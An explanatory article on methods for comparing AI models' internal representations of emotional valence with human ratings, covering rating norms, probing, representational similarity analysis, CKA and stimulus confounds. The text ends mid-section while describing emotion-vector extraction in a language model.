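# How closely do AI models' representations of emotional valence match human perception?

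## What is emotional valence, and how is human perception of it measured?

Emotional valence is how pleasant or unpleasant something feels or seems, ranging from negative through neutral to positive. A birthday message has positive valence, an unexpected repair bill has negative valence, and a bus timetable is close to neutral for most people. AI models that learn from text, pictures or sound also develop internal patterns of numbers that separate pleasant things from unpleasant ones, and researchers can compare these patterns with human judgments. The comparison matters to psychologists who want to use models in place of human raters, and to anyone building software that responds to people's moods. It also matters for AI safety, because a system that sorts good from bad differently than people do might extend human values to new cases in ways people would reject. Making the comparison requires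 a measure of human perception, and psychologists have several, which do not all measure the same thing.

Valence does not fully describe an emotion. Winning a race and lying in a warm bath both feel pleasant, but they differ in arousal, which is how activated or calm an emotion is. Kuppens, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2013), in *The Relation Between Valence and Arousal in Subjective Experience*, give an example of each combination: excitement is pleasant and activated, calm is pleasant and deactivated, distress is unpleasant and activated, and tiredness is unpleasant and deactivated. A person can also be highly activated without feeling either pleasant or unpleasant, as when they are surprised by news and don't yet know whether it is good or bad.

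### A circle, a V, or many categories

The best-known map of these two dimensions is a circle. Russell (1980), in *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, placed pleasure at 0 degrees, arousal at 90, displeasure at 180 and sleepiness at 270, with other emotion words around the circle. To test the model, 36 students sorted 28 words into eight categories and then arranged the categories in a ring. Ten of them produced exactly the predicted order. Another 34 students, none of whom had taken a psychology course, sorted the words into piles by similarity. Russell turned these piles into a map using multidimensional scaling, which places similar items close together. The misfit fell from .288 with one dimension to .073 with two, but only to .053 with three, suggesting that two were enough. Russell made a third map from direct ratings of pleasure and arousal. Each of the three maps accounted for 94 to 95%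 of the variance in the others. In the map built from the eight categories, "happy" fell at about 8 degrees, "excited" at 49, "tense" at 93, "miserable" at 189 and "calm" at 316.

Ratings of pictures and film clips tend to form a V instead when arousal is plotted against valence. Neutral items get low arousal ratings, and arousal rises as items become more pleasant or more unpleasant. *Facial EMG sensing for monitoring affect using a wearable device* gives a small example, with 25 videos rated on scales from one to nine. The negative videos averaged 3.18 for valence and 6.67 for arousal, the neutral ones 4.65 and 3.42, and the positive ones 6.60 and 5.88.

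The circle and the V conflict less than they seem to. Russell chose 28 words to cover the whole range of feeling, and pleasure and arousal correlated at only .03 across them. The circle therefore shows which combinations of pleasure and arousal people have words for. The V comes closer to showing which combinations are common in a given collection of stimuli, and collections of striking pictures contain few items that are both neutral and highly arousing.

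The V changes with the collection and the people, as that explanation predicts. Kuppens and colleagues analysed eight data sets, with between 80 and 1,417 participants each, and found a V that was consistent on average but weak, with wide variation between individuals. A majority felt excited when they felt good and stressed when they felt bad, while others felt relaxed when they felt good and down when they felt bad. For *On the relationship between valence and arousal in samples across the globe* (2023), Yik, Mues and colleagues asked 8,590 students in 33 societies to recall one clear moment from the day before. In the pooled data, arousal rose with positive valence but not with negative valence, and valence explained between 5% (Finland) and 43% (Beijing) of the variance in arousal. In the word ratings from the *Mexican Spanish adaptation for the Affective Norms for English Words (ANEW)*,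 by contrast, arousal is high for very negative words, falls steeply towards neutral, and then stays almost flat across the positive half, declining slightly. A model whose emotion map forms a V therefore resembles people in a specific way only if people produce the same V for the same items.

Other psychologists doubt that two dimensions are enough to describe emotion. *Self-report captures 27 distinct categories of emotion bridged by continuous gradients* (Cowen and Keltner, 2017) identifies 27 distinguishable varieties of emotion, including amusement, awe and horror, in people's reports of what they felt while watching 2,185 short videos. The varieties blend gradually into one another, such as from anxiety through fear to horror. *Clarifying the Conceptualization, Dimensionality, and Structure of Emotion* (Cowen and Keltner, 2018), a reply to critics, adds that ratings on 34 emotion categories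 largely captured the information in 14 general scales such as valence and arousal, but the general scales could not recover the categories.

In *A shared structure for emotion experiences from narratives, videos and everyday life*, Han, The COVID-Dynamic Team and Adolphs (2024) came to nearly the opposite conclusion from Cowen and Keltner. More than a thousand participants rated about 150 short narratives, about 1,000 of Cowen and Keltner's clips and over 10,000 moments from their own lives. Three or four dimensions were enough to describe each set of ratings. Valence was the largest, accounting for 48% of the shared variance for narratives, 41% for videos and 25% for everyday life. The ratings formed no clear clusters, even for "basic" emotions such as fear.

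Much of this dispute is about what counts as a dimension. Han and colleagues used factor analysis, which looks for a few axes that account for most of the shared variation. Cowen and Keltner counted every pattern that people report reliably and that the other patterns do not already explain. Both findings can be true, since people can consistently tell awe from calm even if awe adds very little to the total variance. Because valence accounts for so much of the variation, a model that represents valence correctly may score well overall but fail to separate emotions that people easily tell apart.

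### Perceived emotion, felt emotion and word meaning

When a listener enjoys a sad song, the emotion they recognise in the music (the perceived emotion) is negative, but the emotion the music causes in them (the felt emotion) is at least partly positive. The word "sad" also has a negative meaning, independent of any music. A researcher who asks for "the valence" of the song could get any of these three, and studies of AI models often compare a model with whichever one the data set contains.

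Philosophers of music have long disagreed about whether music expresses emotion without causing it, as cognitivists hold, or works by causing real emotion in the listener, as emotivists hold. In *Modeling Music Emotion Judgments Using Machine Learning Methods*, Vempala and Russo (2018) looked for evidence of both in listeners' ratings. Sixty people rated the valence and arousal of excerpts of blues, metal, pop and R&B, and the instructions deliberately did not specify perceived or felt emotion. Sensors recorded their heart rate, breathing, skin conductance and the activity of two facial muscles. One set of small neural networks predicted the ratings from the sound, another from the bodily signals, and a third from both. In the combined network, valence judgments depended mostly on the sound and arousal judgments mostly on the bodily signals. Vempala and Russo interpret this as valence following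 perceived emotion and arousal following felt emotion. Their interpretation assumes that sound features stand for perception and bodily signals for feeling, which they admit is crude, and the study used only sixty excerpts. Still, it suggests that when the instructions don't specify which emotion to rate, people may base their valence ratings more on the emotion they perceive in a song and their arousal ratings more on the emotion they feel.

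The confusion between what a reader feels and what a word represents is harder to see with single words. Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert, whose 2013 ratings are among the most widely used, asked people to rate how they felt while reading each word, so the ratings nominally measure felt emotion. *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024) reprints the instructions. But a person who gives "funeral" a very low score is probably not grieving. Han and colleagues find it unlikely that reading one word stirs much feeling, and argue that raters rely instead on what the word is supposed to represent.

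The general layout of emotions looks much the same whichever target researchers choose. Russell had 343 students rate how well each of 518 adjectives described their feelings that day, and the 28 test words again fell roughly in a circle, although the two main components explained only 45.8% of the variance. Han and colleagues compared how 18 rating scales correlate with one another for narratives, videos and everyday life, and the three patterns matched at .91 to .95. However, in Russell's account, people use their knowledge of emotion concepts to describe their own states, so some of the order in their reports of feeling may come from word meaning. A model trained only on text could then reproduce the circle by learning what emotion words mean. Ratings for the different targets diverge on particular items, like the sad song, so the choice of target matters most when comparing models with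 people on those items.

### How norms are made

Most comparisons rely on norms, which are published lists of items with average human ratings. For *The Glasgow Norms* (Scott, Keitel and colleagues, 2018), each participant rated a list of 101 or 150 words on one scale, then rated the whole list on the next, through nine scales. The valence and arousal scales ran from 1 to 9. Some participants had pressed the same key repeatedly, so Scott and colleagues discarded answers given in under 600 milliseconds, about 3% of the total, and averaged the rest.

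| Norms | Items | Method |
|---|---|---|
| ANEW (1999) | 1,034 words | 9-point scales, about 50 raters per word |
| Warriner and colleagues (2013) | 13,915 words | 9-point scales, 18 to 30 raters for most words |
| Glasgow Norms (2018) | 5,553 words | 9-point scales for valence and arousal, about 33 raters per word |
| NRC-VAD (2018; second version 2025) | over 20,000 words; now over 55,000 words and phrases | best–worst scaling in the first version |

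Best–worst scaling replaces numerical ratings with choices. Raters see a few words at a time and pick the most and least positive, and a word's score depends on how often they pick it as one or the other. In *Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance*, Mohammad (2018) used this method to create the NRC-VAD list and reported far higher reliability than in earlier lists. The *NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (2025) adds about 25,000 words, as well as phrases. For pictures, researchers often use OASIS, an open set of images with human ratings of valence and arousal. There are also collections of ratings for music and speech.

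Groups of raters agree very closely on valence and clearly less on arousal. Two sets of average valence ratings for the same 55 words, both collected with the Glasgow procedure, correlated at .97. *Learning and Evaluating Emotion Lexicons for 91 Languages* (2020) compares ratings of 1,032 words from two separate English studies and finds correlations of about .95 for valence and .76 for arousal. So a model that reaches .76 on arousal may agree with one group of people about as well as another group does, but the same score on valence would be poor.

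These figures describe groups, and individuals agree much less. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in test theory, gives a rough idea of how much less. If two averages, each over *k* raters, correlate at *R*, then two single raters should correlate at about

*r* = *R* / (*k* − (*k* − 1)*R*).

With *R* = .97 and *k* = 33, *r* is about .5. The formula treats raters as interchangeable, which is only approximately true, but it shows that a group score can be nearly perfect even when any two people agree only moderately.

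Averaging removes that disagreement, some of which is informative. A word that half the raters love and half hate scores near the middle of the scale, as does a word that leaves everyone indifferent. Words with several meanings get blended scores, so Scott and colleagues also had people rate 379 ambiguous words in separate senses, such as "solution (answer)" and "solution (chemical)". Averaging also hides differences between demographic groups, and Mohammad found statistically significant ones. The Glasgow averages reflect a particular group, since all the raters belonged to the University of Glasgow community, 72% were women, and the mean age was under 22. In *Decoding the essence of two-character Chinese words*, the curve linking valence to arousal, usually a lopsided U, changes shape for the words whose arousal people disagree about most.

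A single scale from unpleasant to pleasant loses information before any ratings are averaged, because a bittersweet feeling can only go in the middle. *How Are You Feeling?* (2013) reports that when people rated pleasantness and unpleasantness on two separate scales, the sum of the two ratings was equivalent to their feelings of arousal. This suggests that part of the apparent distinction between valence and arousal comes from the questionnaire's format.

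### Activations, layers and directions

The easiest way to measure valence in a language model is to ask the model to state a rating. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025) gave several models the same rating tasks as people and told them to reply only with a number. They ran each model twenty times per task, as if it were twenty participants. The models' answers varied less than people's did for every item set and scale. Twenty runs of one model are perhaps closer to one person answering twenty times than to twenty people answering once, and comparing average ratings will not reveal the difference.

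The other way is to look inside the model. A language model breaks text into words and word fragments and turns each into a list of numbers, typically thousands of them. The list then passes through a stack of layers, each of which updates the numbers. Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small model from Google, has 42 layers. The numbers at any layer, called activations, make up the model's internal representation of the text at that point.

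A list of thousands of numbers can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction is an arrow in that space. To find a direction for valence, a researcher can average the activations for many pleasant texts and subtract the average for many unpleasant texts, which gives an arrow *v* pointing from unpleasant to pleasant. For a new text with activations *h*, the product *h* · *v* (the two lists multiplied number by number, with the results added up) measures how far the text lies along the arrow. If the direction is a good one, pleasant texts get higher values than unpleasant ones, even though the model has not been asked about emotion.

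A model's stated ratings and its activations can give very different results. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, had Gemma-2-9B choose an emotion label for Reddit comments that human raters had already labelled. It chose correctly about 19% of the time. They then trained a simple classifier on the activations at each layer for every pair of emotions, such as joy and anger. Average accuracy was above 90% at every layer. In Mistral-7B, another small model, average accuracy ranged from about 55%, close to guessing, at one layer to about 89% at another, so the result can depend heavily on which layer is used.

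Gemma's score and the classifiers' scores come from different tasks, so the more than fourfold gap between them does not mean that Gemma "knows" over four times as much as it states. Gemma had to pick one label out of 28, which is far harder than telling two apart, where guessing already gives 50%. The classifiers also learned from human labels, and Choi and Weber trained and tested them only on comments that the model had labelled correctly, which were presumably the clearer ones. A classifier shows that the activations contain the information in a form that a simple method can extract, but not that the model uses that information when it answers. A stated rating is real behaviour, but it depends on the wording of the prompt and on habits of answering that the model picked up in training. Word norms such as ANEW have also been public for decades, so a model may partly be repeating ratings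 it has read.

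## How is a model's emotion space compared with a human one?

A model's activations for the word "joy" are thousands of numbers, while a person's judgment of the same word may be one rating or a choice between two options. Researchers don't know in advance which of the model's numbers, if any, correspond to which part of the judgment, so they can't match the two directly. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids this problem by comparing the distances between words. If people treat joy as close to calm and far from fear, a researcher can check whether the model's activations for those words follow the same pattern. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced the method in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) to connect brain recordings, behaviour and computer models. A tutorial, *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists*, likens it to comparing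 the layouts of Madison, Wisconsin, and São Paulo, which may be alike even though one city is far larger.

### RSA in a worked example

An RSA begins with a set of items, such as words, sentences or songs, and its result holds only for those items. The researcher builds two dissimilarity matrices, one for the humans and one for the model. Each is a table with one row and one column per item, and each cell holds the distance between two items. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) lists several sources of human distances, including direct judgments of how different two items are and how often people confuse them. Researchers can also have people rate every item on several scales, then measure the distance between two items' lists of ratings. For a model, they usually measure the distance between the items' activations at one layer.

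The researcher also has to choose a distance measure. Euclidean distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between two lists of numbers. Correlation distance is 1 minus the correlation between them, so it ignores how large the numbers are overall. If a model had the same pattern of activations for "annoyed" and "furious", only stronger for "furious", Euclidean distance would separate the words but correlation distance would treat them as identical.

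The distance between joy and fear is the same in either direction, so the lower half of the matrix repeats the upper half. The researcher keeps only the upper triangle, which holds *n*(*n* − 1)/2 distances for *n* items. Four emotions give six distances, shown here with invented numbers for people and two models.

| Pair | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| joy–calm | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| sadness–fear | 3 | 1 | 0 |
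| calm–sadness | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| calm–fear | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| joy–sadness | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| joy–fear | 8 | 7 | 1 |

Next comes a correlation between the columns. Nili and colleagues recommend using ranks, because there is seldom reason to expect a model's distances to grow in a straight line with human ones. The human distances have ranks 1 to 6, and Model A's have ranks 2, 1, 4, 3, 6 and 5. Spearman's rank correlation is

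*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*m*(*m*² − 1)),

where *m* is the number of distances and *d* is the difference between the two ranks of each distance. Every rank differs by one, so Σ*d*² is 6 and *ρ* = 1 − 36/210 = 0.83.

Model B only separates positive emotions from negative ones. Its two values of 0 share the rank 1.5, and its four values of 1 share the rank 4.5. The shortcut formula doesn't allow for ties, but the ordinary correlation between the two columns of ranks is 12/√(17.5 × 12), which is also 0.83.

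The models have the same score but represent the emotions very differently. In Model A, as for people, joy is further from sadness and fear than calm is. In Model B, joy and calm are at one point and sadness and fear are at another, so an application built on it could not tell a frightened message from a sad one. Model B still scores well because the largest human distances are all between a positive emotion and a negative one. Since valence dominates real ratings too, a high RSA score on emotional items is weak evidence that a model represents anything beyond valence. A simple way to test whether it does is to repeat the analysis on the negative items alone, if there are enough of them.

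The choice of correlation also matters. Kendall's *τ*ₐ is the number of pairs of distances that the model puts in the same order as people do, minus the number it reverses, divided by the total number of pairs. Model A gets 12 of the 15 pairs right and 3 wrong, for a score of 0.60. Model B gets 8 right and ties on the other 7, for 0.53. Nili and colleagues recommend *τ*ₐ whenever some candidate models predict ties. In their simulation, Spearman's correlation ranked two crude category models significantly above the model that had generated the data, while *τ*ₐ ranked the true model first. Ties mainly arise in matrices that researchers write by hand to express a hypothesis. In a real network, small random differences would break the ties, and Model B's Spearman score would fall to about 0.69 on average.

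### Chance and the noise ceiling

With only four items, even a score of 0.83 could easily be due to chance. The six distances are not independent, because moving joy changes three of them at once. Treating them as independent would make Model A's score look significant, with a one-sided *p*-value of about .03. The usual test therefore shuffles the item labels of one matrix, so that whole rows and columns move together, and recalculates the score for each arrangement. Four emotions can be arranged in 24 ways. Three of these, including the true one, give Model A a score of at least 0.83, so *p* = 3/24, or .125. For Model B, *p* = 8/24, or .33, because swapping joy with calm or sadness with fear doesn't change its score.

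Nili and colleagues advise using at least seven items, because six have only 720 arrangements, and their software requires 20. Larger sets have too many arrangements to try them all, so researchers draw *K* random shuffles. The *p*-value is (1 + *b*)/(*K* + 1), where *b* is the number of shuffles that score at least as high as the true order. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) uses the same formula. A significant result means only that the two matrices have something in common, which Nili and colleagues consider a very low bar because many quite different models will pass it. Shuffling also cannot show that one model is better than another, because it simulates the case where neither is related to the human data. To compare two models, they recommend testing the difference between the models' scores across at least 12 participants.

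At the top of the scale, the natural reference point is not 1. People disagree with one another, so no single matrix can match all of theirs perfectly. The noise ceiling is an estimate of how well a perfect model would score given that disagreement, and Nili and colleagues calculate it as a range:

- upper bound: the average correlation between each person's matrix and the mean matrix of the whole group
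- lower bound: the average correlation between each person's matrix and the mean matrix of everyone else

The upper bound is too high because the mean includes each person's own data, and the lower bound is too low because a mean over a limited number of people is still noisy. If the range were .40 to .48, a model at .45 would be as good as the data could show. If it were .90 to .95, a model at .83 would be missing something that people share.

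Some studies use a simpler reference, the correlation between two random halves of the participants. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 211 students with several language models on 240 sentences, including emotional, sarcastic and slang ones. The students and models rated each sentence on 40 questions, such as how positive or sentimental it was, and the distance between two sentences was how far apart their ratings were. GPT-4's average ratings for each type of sentence correlated with the students' at about .60 to .90. Its distances between individual sentences matched the students' less well, at about .50 to .85, with the highest correlations for emotional and conventional sentences. Part of this drop is expected, because averaging over a type of sentence removes noise that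 remains in the individual distances. For Llama-3.2, a much smaller model, the correlations for distances were mostly between .10 and .35, and almost exactly zero for sarcasm.

How much of the drop is noise depends on how closely two halves of the human group agree. Bollepally and colleagues report correlations of .95 to 1.00 in one set of results and .75 to .85 in another. By the lower range, GPT-4 appears to reach human level on its best sentence types. But a model could score higher than the correlation between halves, because noise in both halves lowers it. By a variant of the Spearman–Brown formula, if the halves correlate at *r*, a perfectly accurate model could reach about √(2*r*/(1 + *r*)) against the full group. For *r* = .80 that is .94, so GPT-4 probably has room to improve even by the lower range.

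### Other methods, and what each one ignores

RSA compares only the distances between items, so its score would stay the same if a model's valence axis were reversed, with funerals at the positive end and weddings at the negative end. Two other methods do use an axis. One, principal component analysis, finds the direction *u* along which the activations vary most. Each item's position on it is (*h* − *h̄*) · *u*, where *h* is the item's activations and *h̄* is the average over all items. The researcher then correlates these positions with human valence ratings. Because the ratings aren't used to find *u*, a high correlation means that valence is one of the main ways the model separates those items.

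A single component captures only what lies along one direction, and a model may spread valence over several components or represent it clearly in a direction with little variance. The main component also depends on which words are tested. In a list of emotion words it may well be valence, but if the list also includes words for furniture, it may separate feelings from objects. The valence axis can thus be unstable even when the emotion geometry is stable. A researcher who searches fifty components for the one that best matches the ratings will find a fairly good match by chance.

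A linear probe uses the ratings to find the direction. It predicts an item's valence as *w* · *h* + *b*, choosing the weights *w* and the constant *b* to minimise the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. The test has to use items that were not used to fit the probe, because with thousands of activations and a few hundred words, a probe without a penalty can fit any ratings perfectly, even random ones. A probe can predict valence accurately from a direction that accounts for a tiny share of the variance, even if the model's layout as a whole is nothing like a human one.

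Neuroscientists use a similar method to predict brain activity from a network's activations, and it has raised similar doubts. In *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, Malhotra and Bowers (2024) examined which visual features account for a well-known ranking of networks by how well they predict brain data. They concluded that good predictions are not a good measure of how closely a network aligns with the brain.

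Procrustes fitting lays one map over the other. Let *X* hold the model's coordinates, with one row per item, and *Y* the human ones, both centred and scaled to the same size. The method finds the rotation or reflection *Q* that makes ‖*X* − *YQ*‖² smallest. The gap left for each item shows where the maps disagree, which a single correlation can't. Fitting a model's two-dimensional map of emotion words to Russell's circle, for instance, might reveal that "surprised" is the only word far out of place. The fit ignores orientation, so reversing the model's valence axis would not change it. But it cannot stretch one axis more than another, so a model that had the emotions in the right order around a flattened circle would fit less well.

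Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is closer to RSA. It also uses a table of similarities between items, *K* = *XX*ᵀ for the model and *L* = *YY*ᵀ for people, where each entry is the product of two items' rows, multiplied number by number and added up. After centring both tables so that their rows and columns average zero,

CKA = Σ*K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ*K*ᵢⱼ² × Σ*L*ᵢⱼ²).

The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) interprets the CKA score, which runs from 0 to 1, as the cosine of the angle between the two tables. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) explains that CKA ignores rotation, the order of the neurons and overall scale. Unlike rank correlation, CKA gives large differences more weight, so the strongest axes dominate. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compared brains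 and models viewing scenes. Replacing RSA with CKA in that comparison gave a similar overall pattern (the two sets of scores correlated at .91) but raised the scores of one high-level visual region and lowered those of early visual areas. On emotional items, a strong valence axis could produce a high CKA score even if the model represented the finer distinctions badly.

CKA also has a misleading zero. Gröger and colleagues show that unrelated representations get positive scores, and that these grow with the number of dimensions relative to the number of items. For two tables of independent random numbers with *n* rows, and with *p* and *q* columns, the expected score is roughly

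√( *p*/(*p* + *n*) × *q*/(*q* + *n*) ).

For the 28 words in Russell's test (*n* = 28), two models with 4,096 activations each would score about .99 by chance, and one such model compared with human ratings on two scales would score about .26. Real activations are less spread out than random numbers, so the true baseline would be lower, but it could still be substantial with small sets of emotion words. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses this bias with a corrected formula, and Gröger and colleagues use shuffling to set a new zero point for any measure.

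Choosing the best layer inflates scores in a similar way, because the maximum of many chance results is higher than their average. Gröger and colleagues find that this inflation grows with the number of layers searched, so a deeper model can look more human-like only because it has more layers to choose from. Repeating the whole search on every shuffle and comparing the best real score with the best shuffled ones corrects for this. After these corrections, Gröger and colleagues found that global measures no longer provided most of their evidence for the popular hypothesis that networks trained on text and networks trained on images converge on the same geometry as they grow. The networks still agreed about which items are nearest neighbours.

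Triplet judgments measure similarity without rating scales. A person sees three items and picks the odd one out, and the similarity of two items is the probability that neither is picked, averaged over all possible third items. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* applies this definition to 1,854 everyday objects. These objects form over a billion triplets, so researchers collect judgments on a sample and fit a model that predicts the rest. They can also put the question to a language model in words. This doesn't require access to the model's internal workings, which for many leading systems are not available outside the companies that built them, as Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. If researchers do have access to the activations, they can simulate the choice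 by finding the two items with the most similar activations and picking the third as the odd one out.

A triplet choice doesn't show how close the decision was or why the person made it. For example, someone picking the odd one out of a puppy, a snarling wolf and a birthday cake will reject the cake if they are thinking about kinds of things, but the wolf if they are thinking about feelings. A study of valence therefore needs instructions that specify which kind of similarity to judge.

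All of these comparisons assume that the model's "joy" corresponds to people's "joy". Gromov-Wasserstein matching drops that assumption and looks for the pairing under which the two sets of distances agree best. It searches for the plan *T* that minimises

Σ (*D*ᵢⱼ − *D*′ₖₗ)² *T*ᵢₖ *T*ⱼₗ,

where *D* holds the human distances, *D*′ holds the model's, and *T*ᵢₖ is the weight with which human item *i* goes to model item *k*. If the plan pairs each item with itself, the two structures agree in detail, since nothing but the distances guided it. Asanuma, Koide-Majima and colleagues (2025), in *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips*, use the method to compare people's and models' emotion ratings of videos, counting exact matches separately from matches within the same emotional category.

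Matching without labels can also reverse valence. In the worked example, pairing each emotion with itself gives Model A a total squared difference of 9. The best of the 24 one-to-one pairings gives 3, but it pairs human joy with the model's sadness, sadness with calm, calm with fear, and fear with joy. Each pair joins a pleasant emotion with an unpleasant one. You cannot tell from distances alone which side of the space is pleasant, so you need at least one labelled item or a rating.

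### The problem of confounded stimuli

The main criticism of RSA is that two systems can have similar distances for unrelated reasons. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two imagined systems, one that responds only to how shiny objects are and another that responds only to their shape. If the shiny objects in a collection also happen to be round, the two systems will have nearly the same dissimilarity matrix. Similarly, if happy photographs are mostly bright and sad ones mostly dark, a program that measures brightness will reproduce some of the human distances.

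Dujmović and colleagues trained networks to rely on a single pixel and tested how closely their representations could still match those of a normal network. They started with a network that classified ordinary photographs into ten categories and measured the distances between the categories in its activations. They then added one coloured pixel to every photograph. Its position indicated the category, and the distances between the ten positions resembled the distances between the categories in the first network. A second network, trained on the altered photographs, classified them perfectly but performed near chance when the pixel was removed, so it had learned almost nothing about the objects. Yet on photographs with the pixel, its representational similarity analysis (RSA) score with the normal network was close to the ceiling. The score was much lower when the pixel positions were unrelated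 to the first network's distances.

The trick also worked with brain data. A network that relied on small patches matched recordings from macaque visual cortex as well as a normally trained network did. In the final experiment, Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels according to the ordinary hierarchy of the six categories, without using the brain data. Animate things went in one area and inanimate things in another, with faces close to other faces. The resulting networks matched human brain scans as well as a normal network did, while networks with randomly placed pixels matched them less well.

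The last result is the most relevant to emotion because sets of emotional stimuli often have a similar hierarchy, divided first into pleasant and unpleasant and then into varieties of each. A model could therefore get a fairly high score without representing valence if it represented something else that follows those groupings, such as topic, loudness or colour. These experiments show what can happen but, as Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge, not whether confounds explain published results.

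A comparison needs more than one set of items, even if a representation is defined as a pattern of similarities, so that two systems with the same pattern have the same representation. Dujmović and colleagues argue that the pattern itself changes with the stimuli, so two systems can match closely on one set of images and hardly at all on another from the same categories. The reason for a match matters a good deal if a model will meet situations unlike its test items, since new situations may separate features that used to occur together.

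Better stimuli are the most direct remedy. A researcher who suspects brightness can include bright sad pictures and dark happy ones. Dujmović and colleagues also recommend "controversial" stimuli, chosen because two models make different predictions about them. When changing the stimuli is impractical, a statistical correction can help with known confounds. The researcher builds a third matrix from the suspected feature and calculates the partial correlation

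*r* = (*r*₁₂ − *r*₁₃*r*₂₃) / √((1 − *r*₁₃²)(1 − *r*₂₃²)),

where 1 is people, 2 is the model and 3 is the confound. Suppose people and the model correlate at .60, and brightness correlates with each at .70. The partial correlation is then only .22. The calculation cannot remove a confound that nobody has thought of, and Dujmović and colleagues know of no statistical method that can do so for rich stimuli such as photographs.

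Another suggestion is to use several measures together, because they can disagree. For example, the ranking of twelve audio models by how well they match human emotion judgments depends on the metric. If every metric gives the same answer, the answer probably doesn't come from a quirk of one formula. But a confound in the stimuli can raise all of the scores at once, so controlled items are still needed even when the metrics agree. A further check is to simulate data from a known model and see whether the method identifies that model. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) describes this as the gold standard for testing a comparison method.

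A low RSA score can also mislead. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, consider four artificial neurons that respond to positions on a ring. Sliding all four preferred positions around the ring by an angle *φ* loses no information, and a simple readout can still recover every position exactly. But the similarity between stimuli a quarter-turn apart equals sin *φ* cos *φ*, which ranges from 0 to one half, so two equally good codes can have quite different similarity matrices. Their proof covers only tasks in which all positions on the ring are interchangeable, which is not true of an emotion circle, because its pleasant and unpleasant sides differ in ways that matter. But the problem is not limited to rings. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that RSA scores can change when a network holds extra copies of a feature.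 *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyzes simple linear networks mathematically and finds that RSA reliably tracks what a network computes only if constraints force the network into one particular geometry.

Causal tests provide stronger evidence than any comparison of matrices. A researcher can change one property of the input, or alter the activations along a supposed valence direction, and check whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. If a model's judgments of photographs change with brightness while the content stays fixed, its similarity to people was at least partly accidental. Without intervening, a researcher can still compare individual decisions. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, estimate how strongly each of two systems leans towards an answer on each item, then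 correlate these estimates. This method excludes information that doesn't affect the decision, but a shared confound that does affect it would remain.

### What lies behind a moderate score

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, show how much a single RSA score can leave out. They used 4.7 million human odd-one-out choices among pictures of 1,854 objects. They also simulated 20 million choices for VGG-16, an image-classification network that many vision scientists use, by pairing the two images with the most similar activations. They then gave each object scores on a small set of dimensions, fitted to predict the choices. The scores could not be negative, and most had to be zero, which tends to produce dimensions that people can name, such as "food-related" or "round". The human choices needed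 68 dimensions and the network's needed 70.

The overall RSA correlation was .55, a moderate match, and comparing individual dimensions helps explain it. The best-matching pairs of human and network dimensions correlated at up to .80, and the correlations declined gradually across the remaining pairs. It took 40 of the network's dimensions to account for 95% of the variance in human similarity that the whole set explained, so the score did not depend on a few chance matches. But when two raters classified the dimensions by the kind of property they reflected, most of the human ones concerned meaning, while many of the network's were visual or a mixture of the two. The raters agreed on 82% of these judgments, and a third rater settled the rest.

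Some dimensions that looked alike in people and the network turned out to differ. Both had a dimension for animals, for example. In the human one, animals scored highly and other things did not. In the network's, some animals scored very low, while cages and wire mesh scored high, perhaps because photographs of animals often contain them. The network's dimensions had seemed coherent and meaningful when examined with standard interpretability techniques, including generating images that maximise a dimension, and the mismatch became clear only when they were compared directly with the human ones.

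Mahner and colleagues also removed one dimension at a time and measured how the predicted choices changed. Removing dimensions of meaning changed the human choices most, while removing visual and mixed dimensions changed the network's choices most. In a sizable fraction of triplets, people and the network picked the same odd one out for different reasons.

These percentages are not estimates for emotion, since the pictures showed ordinary objects and VGG-16 learned to name them, with no training on feelings. But a researcher could easily use the same method to study emotion, by extracting dimensions from odd-one-out choices about emotional pictures and checking whether a model's apparent valence dimension also responds to sunlight or bright colours. The kind of training may affect the result. CLIP, a network that learns to match images with written descriptions, had a weaker visual bias than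 VGG-16, which suggests that learning from language brings the dimensions a network uses somewhat closer to those people use.

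## Do language models arrange emotion words and texts by valence as people do?

The most detailed evidence comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 language model from the AI company Anthropic. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, extracted an emotion vector for each of 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "guilty" and "desperate". An emotion vector is a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to one emotion concept.

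They began by having Claude write one-paragraph stories in which a character feels a given emotion. Each emotion got 12 stories on each of 100 topics, which makes 205,200 stories in all. Because the topics were the same for every emotion, a difference between the "proud" and "guilty" stories should not arise just because one set is about graduations and the other about car accidents. They then ran the stories through Claude and averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token (a word or word fragment) onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. Averaging again over all of an emotion's stories gave one list of numbers, *h̄*ₑ, for each emotion *e*. Subtracting the average over all emotions, *h̄*, removed whatever the stories had in common, such as being short pieces of fiction:

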